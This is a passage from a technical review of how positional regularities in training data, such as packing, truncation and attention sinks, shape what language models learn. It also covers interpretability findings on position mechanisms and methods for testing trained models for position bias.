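Repetition can change this result. When Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on only two batches, its predictions matched the frequencies at the start of windows much better than those one token later. At an offset of 1,024 tokens, the median mismatch was close to the maximum. With so few windows, each string always appears at the same position, so the arbitrary cuts become a regularity, and the model can tie memorised text to the start of a window. Beam's developers avoided repeating the same windows by choosing new cut points for long documents on every pass over the data. Their method also scattered the pieces of each document. It made training smoother in small trials, but the developers did not report its effect on position dependence.

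Packing methods that keep documents whole increase alignment. The method in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) cuts only documents longer than the window and then combines the pieces without breaking them. Index 0 therefore always holds the start of a document or of a later piece of a long one. Beam's second training phase discarded documents that were too long, so every window began with a document's opening. It used a best-fit rule, which puts each document into the partly filled window with the least free space that can still hold it. Since a document gets a new window only when it fits nowhere else, long documents are more likely to come first. If legal texts are longer than news reports, legal openings will be overrepresented at index 0.

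Masks between documents preserve patterns tied to a token's position in its document, wherever the window begins. They prevent tokens from attending to earlier documents, so the first token of each document can attend only to itself, like the first token of a window. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that this masking gave lower perplexity than ordinary causal masking with any of the packing strategies it compared. The test scored each document separately, which resembles masked training, so part of the gain may come from that similarity.

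The effect of truncation depends on which end it removes. Keeping the first 256 tokens of each text leaves every opening at index 0 but removes the endings of longer texts. Formulaic closings then remain only in short texts, at earlier positions than in the full collection. Truncating the end also strengthens an existing skew towards early material, as in retrieval datasets where the relevant passage tends to come near the start. Keeping the last 256 tokens preserves all the endings but puts the middle of long texts at index 0.

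Filtering can remove patterns before the text is tokenized. Freeburg describes the filter used to build C4, a large collection of web text. It kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation, which removed most headings, including the titles that open many pages. A count on C4 will therefore understate how regular the openings of the original pages were.

A model is trained to predict the first word of a window only if a start token precedes it, because otherwise there is nothing to predict the word from. As Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, a model with a start token has to learn a single fixed distribution for the first word, which is the first row of the table of counts. Open-weight models differ in whether they use a start token, and the choice seems to matter little for general ability. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings,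 models of about 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens scored 59.13% with a start token and 59.03% without one.

Whether a start token always comes first in training affects the attention sink, as the earlier results for Llama and Qwen suggested. In the training runs of *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model trained with a start token always in first place lost its sink when run without that token, while a model trained without one still formed a slightly weaker sink.

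*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* provides more direct evidence that the data can move a sink. It measures the share of heads that give a token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In normal training, this share was 18% for the first token. Replacing the first token of every training window with a random one raised it to 27%. Replacing the first two moved the sink to the second token, which had a share of 14%, compared with 2% for the first. Putting the same fixed token in second or third place in every window moved the sink to that token. The architecture was the same throughout, so the tokens in the first few positions must have caused the shift.

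### Distances between positions

Cirrincione compares the rows of the table with the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j) = \sqrt{\sum_v\left(\sqrt{\mu_i(v)}-\sqrt{\mu_j(v)}\right)^2}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ for distributions with no token in common. In the two-position dataset it is 0.460. A grid of the distances between all pairs of positions makes a good first plot. Cirrincione's grid, for an artificial collection with different statistics at the beginning, middle and end of each sequence, shows these three parts as blocks. Sparse counts distort this measure as well. For example, if each of two positions has a token from only one text, their distance is 1.41 unless the two tokens match.

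Cirrincione then proposes that an ideal encoding should reproduce these distances, so that positions with similar words get similar vectors. Multidimensional scaling, a method that turns a table of distances into coordinates, constructs the vectors. A quantity called stress measures how far any other set of position vectors $p_i$ departs from the target:

$$\mathrm{stress}(P) = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert - d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j)^2}.$$

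A vector with one component $\sqrt{\mu_i(v)}$ for each token has exactly the required distances, and $n$ such vectors always fit into $n-1$ dimensions, so an exact match is always possible with enough dimensions. In the experiments, the constructed vectors reach zero stress once they have enough components. The paper argues that an exact match is impossible in general because the space of distributions is curved, but this contradicts the definition of the distance.

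Cirrincione compared five sets of vectors on SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, and IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. The last row of this table follows from the formula:

| Vectors | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed from the counts | 0 | 0 |
| ALiBi | 0.563 | 3.051 |
| Sinusoidal | 272 | 1,134 |
| Rotary | 279 | 1,140 |
| Random | 1,337 | 4,618 |
| Same vector at every position | 1 | 1 |

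The paper gives the range of stress as 0 to 1, but most of these values are far above 1 because of differences in scale. A sinusoidal vector with 768 components has length 19.6, while no Hellinger distance exceeds 1.41. Even in the two-position dataset, the four-component sinusoidal vectors for positions 0 and 1 are 0.959 apart instead of 0.460, which gives a stress of 1.18. Dividing both vectors by 2.1 reduces the stress almost to zero, yet the next weight matrix in a network could reverse that change. By this measure, sinusoids are also far worse than giving every position the same vector, which would provide no positional information. A fairer comparison would first rescale each encoding to its best fit, which keeps stress between 0 and 1.

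Cirrincione says that lower stress does not guarantee better accuracy, and reports no accuracy for models that use the constructed vectors. There is also reason to expect a mismatch between the two, because the Hellinger distance captures which tokens appear at a position but ignores how they relate to their neighbours. In a simplified account of training where the attention weights barely change, Cirrincione concludes that positions with identical token distributions receive identical vectors. In the coin-toss texts, all positions have identical distributions, but a predictor that sees only the previous symbol has to tell odd positions from even ones. Word order also matters in ordinary prose, even though randomly cut windows of it have nearly identical distributions at every index.

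The theory partly justifies sinusoids. If the Hellinger distance between two positions depends only on how far apart they are, the matrix behind the scaling method has approximately sinusoidal eigenvectors. This supports using sines and cosines, but not the particular frequencies of the 2017 formula or their equal weights. The assumption that distance depends only on separation fails when there is a special token at index 0.

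Cirrincione's separation theorem states that the best possible learned table gives every position a different vector if the average embedding differs between positions, swapping two positions increases the loss, and the attention weights do not erase the difference. Cirrincione proves this by assuming that two rows are equal and moving them slightly apart in the direction that lowers the loss. Neither this theorem nor the paper's necessity theorem includes the causal mask, which can distinguish two positions in a decoder even if their rows are the same.

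The experiments hardly test the theorem, because the rows would have been distinct without any training. Random vectors with 768 components are practically never equal. In a BERT model trained from scratch on SST-2, the smallest distance between two rows was 0.70 at the start and changed by less than 1% over three epochs. In the standard pretrained BERT, the distance was 0.35 and also stayed almost constant.

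Another conjecture is that learned vectors grow further apart with distance whenever the token distributions do. Cirrincione tested it on triples of positions, counting a violation when the nearer of two positions to the third had the more distant vector. Random vectors would violate the order about 50% of the time. The violation rate was 25.4% for pretrained BERT and 48.2% for the model trained from scratch. The vectors constructed from the counts violated it 22.0% of the time, which Cirrincione presents as support for the conjecture. But those vectors reproduce the Hellinger distances exactly, so the figure only shows that SST-2 breaks the conjecture's premise in 22% of cases. The proof for the simplified account of training also has a gap, because it derives upper limits for two distances and then assumes that the distances are in the same order as their limits.

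The most direct test of whether data shapes the table is the correlation between the distances among BERT's rows and the Hellinger distances in SST-2. The correlation was 0.168 for the pretrained model, or about 3% of the variation, and 0.036 for the model trained from scratch. Even the higher correlation is hard to interpret because BERT learned its table mainly from books and Wikipedia, not film reviews. BERT's low rate of order violations shows that nearby positions have similar vectors, but that could be because word order is generally useful. Separating this explanation from the effect of where tokens appear in the data would require training the same model on collections that differ only in which tokens appear at which positions.

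## How training turns a regularity of place into a prediction

A position-dependent pattern in the data can affect a model's predictions only if information about position can reach the logits. In a transformer, this can happen in two ways. A position vector can raise or lower the logits directly, or it can change which tokens the model attends to and therefore what information it uses to make predictions.

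### From a position vector straight to the logits

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. The vector that the final matrix $U$ turns into logits is therefore a sum, which still contains the token's embedding and its position vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, multiply out such sums to follow each path separately. Leaving out normalisation, the logits at position $t$ are

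$$U e(x_t) + U p_t + U(\text{outputs of the layers}).$$

The first term depends only on the current token, so training can fit it to predict which tokens tend to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues leave position vectors out of their equations, but applying the same step to those vectors gives the second term, which adjusts each token's logit by a fixed amount at each position.

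The two-position dataset from the previous section shows how training sets this term. "The" has probability 0.5 at position 0 and 0.1 at position 1. A decoder predicts each token from the vector one place earlier, so let a start token precede each text, and let $p_t$ be the position vector from which the model predicts word $t$. With only two alternatives, the difference between their logits is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. To match the dataset's probabilities, the model must produce log-odds of 0 at position 0 and −2.197 at position 1.

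If $z_t$ is the model's log-odds for "The" at position $t$, the derivative of the average loss there is the model's probability minus the frequency in the data:

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_t} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}} - \mu_t(\text{The}).$$

Suppose both values start at 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. The gradient at position 0 is zero. At position 1 it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so gradient descent lowers $z_1$ until the probability reaches 0.1.

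A learned table with one number per position stores 0 and −2.197. A row for position 2 would receive no gradient, so if it also started at 0, the model would give "The" a probability of 0.5 there, regardless of the data. Adding a bias shared by all positions would lower this probability to 0.32, close to the overall frequency of 0.3, because training would put part of the correction into the bias.

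Sinusoidal vectors can fit the same two values with $z_t = 4.78\cos t - 4.78$. At position 2 this formula gives log-odds of −6.77, or a probability of about 0.001. But the training data does not determine that number, since other weights on the four-component vectors fit positions 0 and 1 equally well:

| Components in use | Formula for the log-odds | Probability of "The" at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
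| Fast cosine and a constant | $4.78\cos t - 4.78$ | 0.001 |
| Fast sine | $-2.61\sin t$ | 0.085 |
| Slow sine | $-219.7\sin 0.01t$ | 0.012 |
| All four, by gradient descent from zero weights | mixture | 0.050 |

Gradient descent gives 0.050 because a correction at one position also changes the log-odds at others, in proportion to the dot product of their position vectors. That product is 2.000 for a position with itself and 1.540 for neighbours, so 77% of each correction at position 1 carries over to positions 0 and 2. Training examples at position 0 reverse the change there, but position 2 has no examples, so its change remains. A model with sinusoidal encodings therefore extends a pattern to positions absent from its training data, whether or not the pattern continues there.

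Even at trained positions, the direct route is limited because it adds the same amount whatever the current token is. In the coin-toss texts of the previous section, position has to reverse the effect of the previous symbol, and the sum of a token term and a position term cannot do that. A feed-forward network can learn the rule because its neurons can respond to combinations of token and position.

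The direct route can be partly checked by measuring how much position information survives to the last layer of a real network. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) used probes to estimate each token's index from the internal vectors of an encoder with absolute position vectors. The probes explained 99% of the variation at the first layer tested and 82% at the fifth, but only 24% at the last (the paper's text gives 34%). In a rotary version of the encoder, they never explained more than 32%. The direct term is therefore probably weak across most of the window. But a pattern at the start of a text requires only a special mark on position 0, which would barely affect the score of a probe that estimates indices up to 512.

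### Position inside the attention score

When position vectors are added to token vectors, the attention score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ has four parts (see the section on sinusoidal vectors). In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) name each part after what the query and key contribute to it. As before, $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices.

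| Term | Formula | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Word-to-word | $e_m^\top M e_n$ | A pronoun attends to a name |
| Word-to-position | $e_m^\top M p_n$ | A certain word attends to the start of the text |
| Position-to-word | $p_m^\top M e_n$ | The opening tokens attend to "Copyright" |
| Position-to-position | $p_m^\top M p_n$ | Every token attends to the previous one |

Ke and colleagues plotted the four terms for a trained BERT on a batch of sentences. The two mixed terms looked nearly uniform, so the word at one end had little effect on which positions a head gave more weight to at the other. They suggest this is because BERT's inputs join sentences in ways that let a word appear almost anywhere. A collection in which licence notices always open the window would give a model more to learn through the mixed terms.

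They then built an encoder without the mixed terms and with separate matrices for words and positions. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 82.96 for a BERT with ordinary absolute position vectors. More than half of the gain came from one test of grammatical acceptability, and the new design also treated BERT's special first token differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the mixed terms hurt performance.

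The position-to-position term seems to matter more in trained encoders. *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021) isolated this term in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, by replacing every word embedding with the average embedding. The resulting attention scores depended largely on the distance between two tokens, even though ALBERT's position vectors encode absolute positions.

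With the four-component sinusoidal vectors, the score from this term peaks at the previous token if $M$ is the backward rotation described earlier, and at the start of the text if $M$ compares every key with the vector for position 0. The second head needs a part of the query that is the same at every position. The slow cosine can serve as that part near the start of the text, where it stays close to 1. The next table gives the scores for a query at position 3, and the attention weights after multiplying those scores by 5.

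| Key position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, score | 0.584 | 1.540 | 2.000 | 1.540 |
| Previous-token head, weight | 0.001 | 0.084 | 0.832 | 0.084 |
| Position-0 head, score | 2.000 | 1.540 | 0.584 | 0.010 |
| Position-0 head, weight | 0.908 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

With only two pairs, the position-0 head would fail in a longer text because position 6 scores 1.958, nearly as high as position 0. More pairs, or a learned table with a distinctive first row, would separate the two positions.

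In small networks made only of attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found a few heads that depended mainly on position, including one that attended to both the current and the previous token. Such a head cannot predict much alone, but later layers can use its output. Suppose a text has mentioned "the red fox" and now reads "the red". A previous-token head has already copied "red" into the vector at "fox". A head in a later layer, which Elhage and colleagues call an induction head, can then attend to "fox" because its predecessor was "red", and raise the logit of "fox". Together, the two heads use a regularity of distance, that what followed a word once tends to follow it again, to make a prediction that works at any index.

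### Neurons that switch on by position

Feed-forward layers also process position. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of decoders from Meta with learned position vectors and 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's feed-forward neurons output zero unless their input is positive, so each neuron is either on or off for a given token. Voita and colleagues recorded how often each neuron was on at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. They calculated the mutual information between each neuron's state and the position, and called a neuron positional if the result exceeded 0.05.

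In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons were each active in certain ranges of positions and inactive elsewhere, almost regardless of the text. The ranges were shifted copies of one another and together covered every position in the context window. A later layer could use which of the ten were active to determine a token's approximate position.

Positional neurons were less precise in larger models. In models below 6.7 billion parameters, the most common type alternated between on and off along the window, but the larger models had no neurons of this type. They relied on broader patterns, such as neurons that are on only before or only after some point. Voita and colleagues suggest that stronger models depend less on absolute position, even though all the models received absolute position vectors.

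They also trained two models with 125 million parameters, the first with position vectors and the second without. Both developed strongly positional neurons, but only the first developed the alternating kind. The alternating neurons were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches and present after 300,000, so fine-grained position can take a long time to learn.

The threshold of 0.05 can exclude neurons that respond only at the start of a text. A neuron that is on for exactly the first ten positions and off for the other 2,038 has a mutual information of only 0.03 nats, or 0.04 bits. The search would miss it, although it would be well suited to recognising a heading or a licence notice. The count of positional neurons is therefore a poor guide to how a model treats the opening tokens.

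Voita and colleagues also applied the final matrix to these neurons' outputs to see what they add to the logits, and found no meaningful preference for particular tokens. This suggests that most of the neurons supply position to later layers instead of promoting words directly. The study did not switch neurons off to see which predictions would change, so the evidence linking these neurons to any regularity in the data is indirect.

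In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found signals for other kinds of position in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with rotary encodings. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of simpler features. Some features tracked distance from the start of the input, and others tracked distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence. The paragraph and sentence features were prominent only before layer 10, while features for the start of the input appeared throughout the network. Adding line breaks purely for formatting did not reset the paragraph features, so they seem to follow real changes of paragraph. Sun and colleagues point out that distance within a sentence could help a model predict the full stop, but they established these features by correlation and did not test that use.

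### How GPT-2 directs attention to position 0

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) gives a more complete causal account of the attention sink in the smallest GPT-2. The paper reports that tokens in the second half of a 40-token input gave position 0 an average of 56.3% of their attention, across all heads in eight of the twelve layers. If attention were spread evenly over the visible tokens, position 0 would get 3.4%.

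GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b$ to every query, and this gives the attention score an additional term:

$$(q_i + b)\cdot k_j = q_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j.$$

The term $b \cdot k_j$ does not depend on the query. If it is large for the key at position 0, every later token attends to that position, whatever the text. The bias therefore has the same effect as the constant component in the position-0 head above.

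The term becomes large in three steps. The model adds row 0 of its position table to the first token's embedding. The first feed-forward network then converts that row into a vector in which three of the 768 components (138, 378 and 447) are extremely large. In later layers, the key matrices turn those components into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. The keys at all other positions point away from the bias.

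Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the account by changing one part of the network at a time:

| Change to the network | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
| Put row 1 of the position table at position 0 | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Ignore the three large components in the keys | 0.367 |
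| Ignore three random components in the keys | 0.563 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 0 and 1 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |

Changing the first token hardly affects the attention sink, but replacing one row of the position table removes it completely. These two swaps show that later layers respond to the position vector after the first feed-forward network has processed it, not to the original row. An analysis of only the raw table and the attention matrices would miss this step.

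Removing the query biases still leaves an attention of 0.251, about seven times the even share, so other parts of the network must contribute. The circuit is also specific to this architecture. Sinks appear in models without query biases, feed-forward networks or position vectors, including the rotary models discussed earlier. Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how a trained position vector controls attention, which is only the first half of the attention route. They did not measure how the sink affects GPT-2's predictions.

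### Fixed-distance attention in rotary models

Rotary models have no position vectors, so they cannot build a previous-token head from a position-to-position term. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B each on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens. They searched for heads that gave, on average, at least 0.1 of their attention to the token exactly $\Delta$ places back. All three models had such heads for values of $\Delta$ below 5.

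Summed over all pairs of components, the rotary score given earlier is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_r A_r \cos\big(\theta_r (i-j) + \varphi_r\big).$$

The sizes $A_r$ and phases $\varphi_r$ normally vary between token pairs, so content affects the score. In the fixed-distance heads, the queries and keys before rotation are almost the same for every token. In each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the queries or of the keys on average. As a result, $A_r$ and $\varphi_r$ are nearly constant, and the score becomes a fixed function of distance, with its peak at the preferred distance.

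In the first layer of Llama and Gemma, the near-constant vectors come from a large component that all token embeddings share and that the query and key matrices pick out. Cheng and colleagues attribute the near-constant vectors in Qwen to large query and key biases, although one sentence in the paper describes the biases as the smaller part.

The fast rotations have the most influence on where attention peaks. Cheng and colleagues divided Qwen's 64 frequencies, and those of the other models, into fast, medium and slow groups, then stopped six rotations in one group at a time. Attention at the preferred distance fell most when they stopped fast rotations and least when they stopped slow ones. This fits the geometry, because only fast rotations change much between adjacent tokens.

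Cheng and colleagues also fed the models random tokens. Most of the heads kept more than half of their score, and many scored higher than on ordinary text. They conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture. The experiment shows that the pattern does not depend on the meaning of the current prompt. But the weights that create the common direction were still the ones learned from real text.

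A mathematical proof covers training in a much simpler network than the large models. The network has two layers with one head each, most of its weights are fixed, and its task is to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. If all tokens share a common component and the cosines add up to a sharp peak, gradient descent produces a fixed-distance head in the first layer. Nobody has proved that these conditions explain how the large models acquired their fixed-distance heads.

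Some heads also gave extra weight to distances of more than 500 tokens, with average scores of around 0.001. That is roughly two or three times what evenly spread attention would give, so this extra weight is slight compared with that on the last few tokens.

### Counting characters to break a line

The mechanisms covered so far use token indices and distances. To break lines in the fixed-width text from the first section, a model needs a character count, which no positional encoding supplies. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku builds and uses this count. In their test line, the likely next word, "aluminum", would run past the margin.

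The count begins with the lengths of individual tokens, which the model's embeddings already contain. Several heads in the first layer then use the last line break as a reference point. One attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. The line must be short if all of this head's attention is on the line break, and longer than the head's range if none is.

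The head converts this information into characters at about four per token. For a head that switches after 4 tokens and has a range of 8, the two extremes correspond to about 16 and 48 characters. The head then raises its estimate if the tokens in its range are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter. Other heads switch at other points in the line, so together the heads give a finer estimate than any one of them. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. The count is still approximate after the early layers, where probes that read it had a typical error of 5 characters.

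Gurnee and colleagues averaged the internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisted curve that lies mostly in six dimensions and resembles the helix in GPT-2's position table. A curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would need some very long vectors to keep 150 values distinguishable, and a separate perpendicular direction for each value, which would take up 150 dimensions.

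The prediction also depends on the line width. The vector at each line break contains the length of the line that just ended. In a later layer, "boundary heads" compare the current character count, as the query, with that length, as the key. Their matrices rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly greater width. A boundary head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width. The previous-token head uses the same rotation, but on token indices instead of character counts.

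A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. One such head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model combines several heads with different offsets, each most sensitive in a different range.

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, the model represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from averaged vectors and tested it on individual tokens. It ranked a place with a true line break above a place without one 91% of the time. On the test line, the most influential feature raised the logit of the line break and lowered that of "aluminum". Other features suppress the line break when the next word only just fits.

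Probes and averages could reveal information that the model never uses, so the interventions are stronger evidence that it uses the count. Removing the count's six dimensions from an early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Overwriting the count in those six dimensions alone moved the predicted break. Similar changes to the estimate of remaining space also altered the prediction. Together these results connect a regularity in the text to particular heads, a measurable internal quantity and a change in the logits.

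A further experiment points to the training data. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which the version-control program Git uses as a delimiter in listings of code changes, where a model may need to count the characters on a line from that mark. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The insertion split the heads' attention between the line break and the new string, and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

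Of 180 two-character strings tested in the same way, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mainly code symbols and delimiters, badly disrupted the prediction. Strings that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. These heads likely learned an exception from code in the training data and wrongly apply it in prose. Testing this directly would require training a model without such code.

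Parts of the mechanism are still unknown. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might take the longest or average the most recent. They also did not explain how it handles next words of several tokens. The model's predictions at the end of a line also differ from what they would be if it simply gave the line break the probability of every word too long to fit.

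*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models by wrapping long documents in the same way, and found that model size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. It found clean one-dimensional curves for quantities that the model could compute locally from a token's identity, and more complicated or incoherent shapes for quantities that required combining information from several positions. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, because it adds up many tokens and still forms a clean curve. The line-break mechanism is therefore a poor guide to how models track other kinds of position.

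## Testing a trained model for dependence on position

Most tests for dependence on position change the position of some text, keep everything else as constant as possible, and compare the model's outputs. Unlike tracing a mechanism inside the network, these tests don't require access to the model's weights or some idea of where to look. Keeping everything else constant is hard because moving text nearly always changes something besides its position.

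| Test | What moves | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole input | Every token, by the same amount | The text and all distances within it | What stands in front of the text |
| Move one item | One answer option, document or instruction | The items and the total length | Labels, neighbours, distance to the question |
| Start later in a known text | The point where the prompt begins | The text used in training | The prompt's words and the passage to be continued |
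| Compare internal contributions | A window sliding over a text | The words that pass through each position | Distance to the predicted word |

### Scoring the difference between positions

Suppose that a model scores 0.70 when the relevant passage is at the start of a document, 0.60 when it is in the middle and 0.42 when it is at the end. The largest gap is the best score minus the worst, which is 0.28. The Position Sensitivity Index (PSI), which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025 for document search, divides that gap by the best score:

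$$\mathrm{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min(s)}{\max(s)} = 1 - \frac{0.42}{0.70} = 0.40.$$

The score at the worst position is therefore 40% lower than the score at the best. Both measures ignore the scores at all other positions. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) points out that this suits a user who mainly wants to know how badly a system can fail.

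If all three scores were half as high, the gap would fall to 0.14 but the PSI would still be 0.40. A system that is equally bad at every position also has a low PSI. Two of the search models that Yu and colleagues trained had a PSI of 0.080, but their average scores were 0.283 and 0.465, so Yu and colleagues read PSI alongside the average. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) pairs PSI with the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to positions with low scores. In the example, the harmonic mean is 0.548 and the ordinary mean is 0.573.

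*PosIR* (2026), a search benchmark, reports that PSI tends to rise with document length. It also suggests that PSI is less informative when scores are generally low, because the scores then lie closer together. If all scores fell by the same proportion, PSI would not change, so low scores reduce PSI only when good positions lose proportionally more than bad ones. Guessing can cause this, for example on a test with four options, where guessing alone scores about 0.25 and keeps the worst score up while the best one falls.

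Random error inflates both measures, since the best and worst of several noisy scores differ even when position has no effect. The inflation grows with the number of positions. With equal noise in every group, chance alone produces a gap about 2.2 times as large for 20 groups as for three, so a PSI from 20 narrow bins can't be compared with one from thirds of a document. To check whether a gap reflects a real effect, one can shuffle each question's results among the positions, recompute the gap, and repeat a thousand times. A real effect should produce a gap larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

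### Shifting the whole input

The cleanest way to shift a text is to change only its position indices. In a model with a table of position vectors, a tester can add row $t + k$ instead of row $t$ to the embedding of token $t$. A 20-token sentence in GPT-2 can then start at any row from 0 to 1,004, with no tokens before it.

Sinha and colleagues used this method in 2022 on models with learned position vectors. Because of packing, such models are trained on sentences that start at many different indices. A model that had learned relative position from this training should process a sentence in much the same way wherever it starts. One of their tests used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model should score the grammatical sentence higher than the ungrammatical one. Shifting sentences lowered performance across several model families and sizes, whether the models were given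 no examples of a task or a full training set.

These models evidently use the absolute index, but the result is weaker evidence that they would mishandle the 500th word of a real document. In packed training text, a token at index 500 has 500 tokens before it, but the shifted sentence has none, so the input is unlike anything in the model's training. To separate the effect of the index from that of the missing text, a tester can compare the sentence at index 0, at index 500 with nothing before it, and at index 500 after 500 tokens of unrelated text. If the model does badly only in the second case, the cause is the missing text, not the index.

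A tester learns nothing about a model with rotary encoding or ALiBi by shifting only the position indices, because the distances between tokens stay the same. If the output changes, the cause is probably rounding or a bug in the code that assigns indices. A NoPE model has no indices to change. To shift the input of any of these models, a tester has to put real tokens before the input.

Those filler tokens can suggest a topic, they compete for attention, and they may occupy position 0, where the attention sink usually forms. Keeping the start token first and repeating the test with several unrelated fillers of the same length helps control for these effects.

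*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) separates two of these effects by measuring how much probability a model gives to the known continuation of a memorised passage with no document, a related document or an unrelated document before the prompt. Comparing no document with an unrelated one shows the general effect of adding text, including the shift in position, and comparing the unrelated document with the related one shows the effect of content. Added text mattered most when the prompt quoted only a short piece of the passage, and much less when it quoted a long one. Most of the passages that switched between memorised and not memorised were close to the threshold, so a yes-or-no measure can make a slight shift in probability look like a large change in behaviour.

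### Moving one item among others

Many applications give a model several items at once, such as answer options or search results. To test for dependence on position, the relevant item is moved through the list while the wording of every item stays the same. Moving it also changes the positions of other items, which can also affect the result. Averaging over several arrangements of the other items reduces this effect.

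In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. They put every correct answer under "(A)", then under "(B)", and so on, and compared the four accuracies. The models ranged in size from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). The next table gives the largest gap in accuracy, in percentage points, for each of four kinds of prompt. The prompts asked for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning, with or without five worked examples.

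| Model | Immediate, no examples | Immediate, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
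| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With five examples in the prompt and no reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from "(A)" to "(B)". The gap was only 5.1 points when the same model was asked to think step by step without examples. Adding examples also raised the gap of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Li and colleagues note that the correct labels in such examples may be unevenly distributed, which would teach the model a preference. The measured gap therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. For the last four models in the table, 13 of the 16 gaps are below 10 points.

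A larger model can have a smaller gap because it answers more questions correctly, even if its preference for a position is just as strong. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly wherever the correct option is placed, and picks "(A)" on the rest. It scores 100% when every correct answer is under "(A)" and 60% when every correct answer is under another option, a gap of 40 points. A model with the same preference that answers 90% correctly wherever the correct option is placed has a gap of only 10 points. To measure the preference itself, a tester can count how often each option appears among the model's wrong answers.

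The test also cannot distinguish a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter A, because the labels were always in alphabetical order. Assigning the letters to the options in random order would separate the two.

Results are less consistent in other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 in all five languages. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 in Arabic but no more than 3.7 in the other four. The tests used 1,425 questions per language, which is enough to rule out noise as the explanation for gaps of 20 or 30 points, but not for gaps of one or two.

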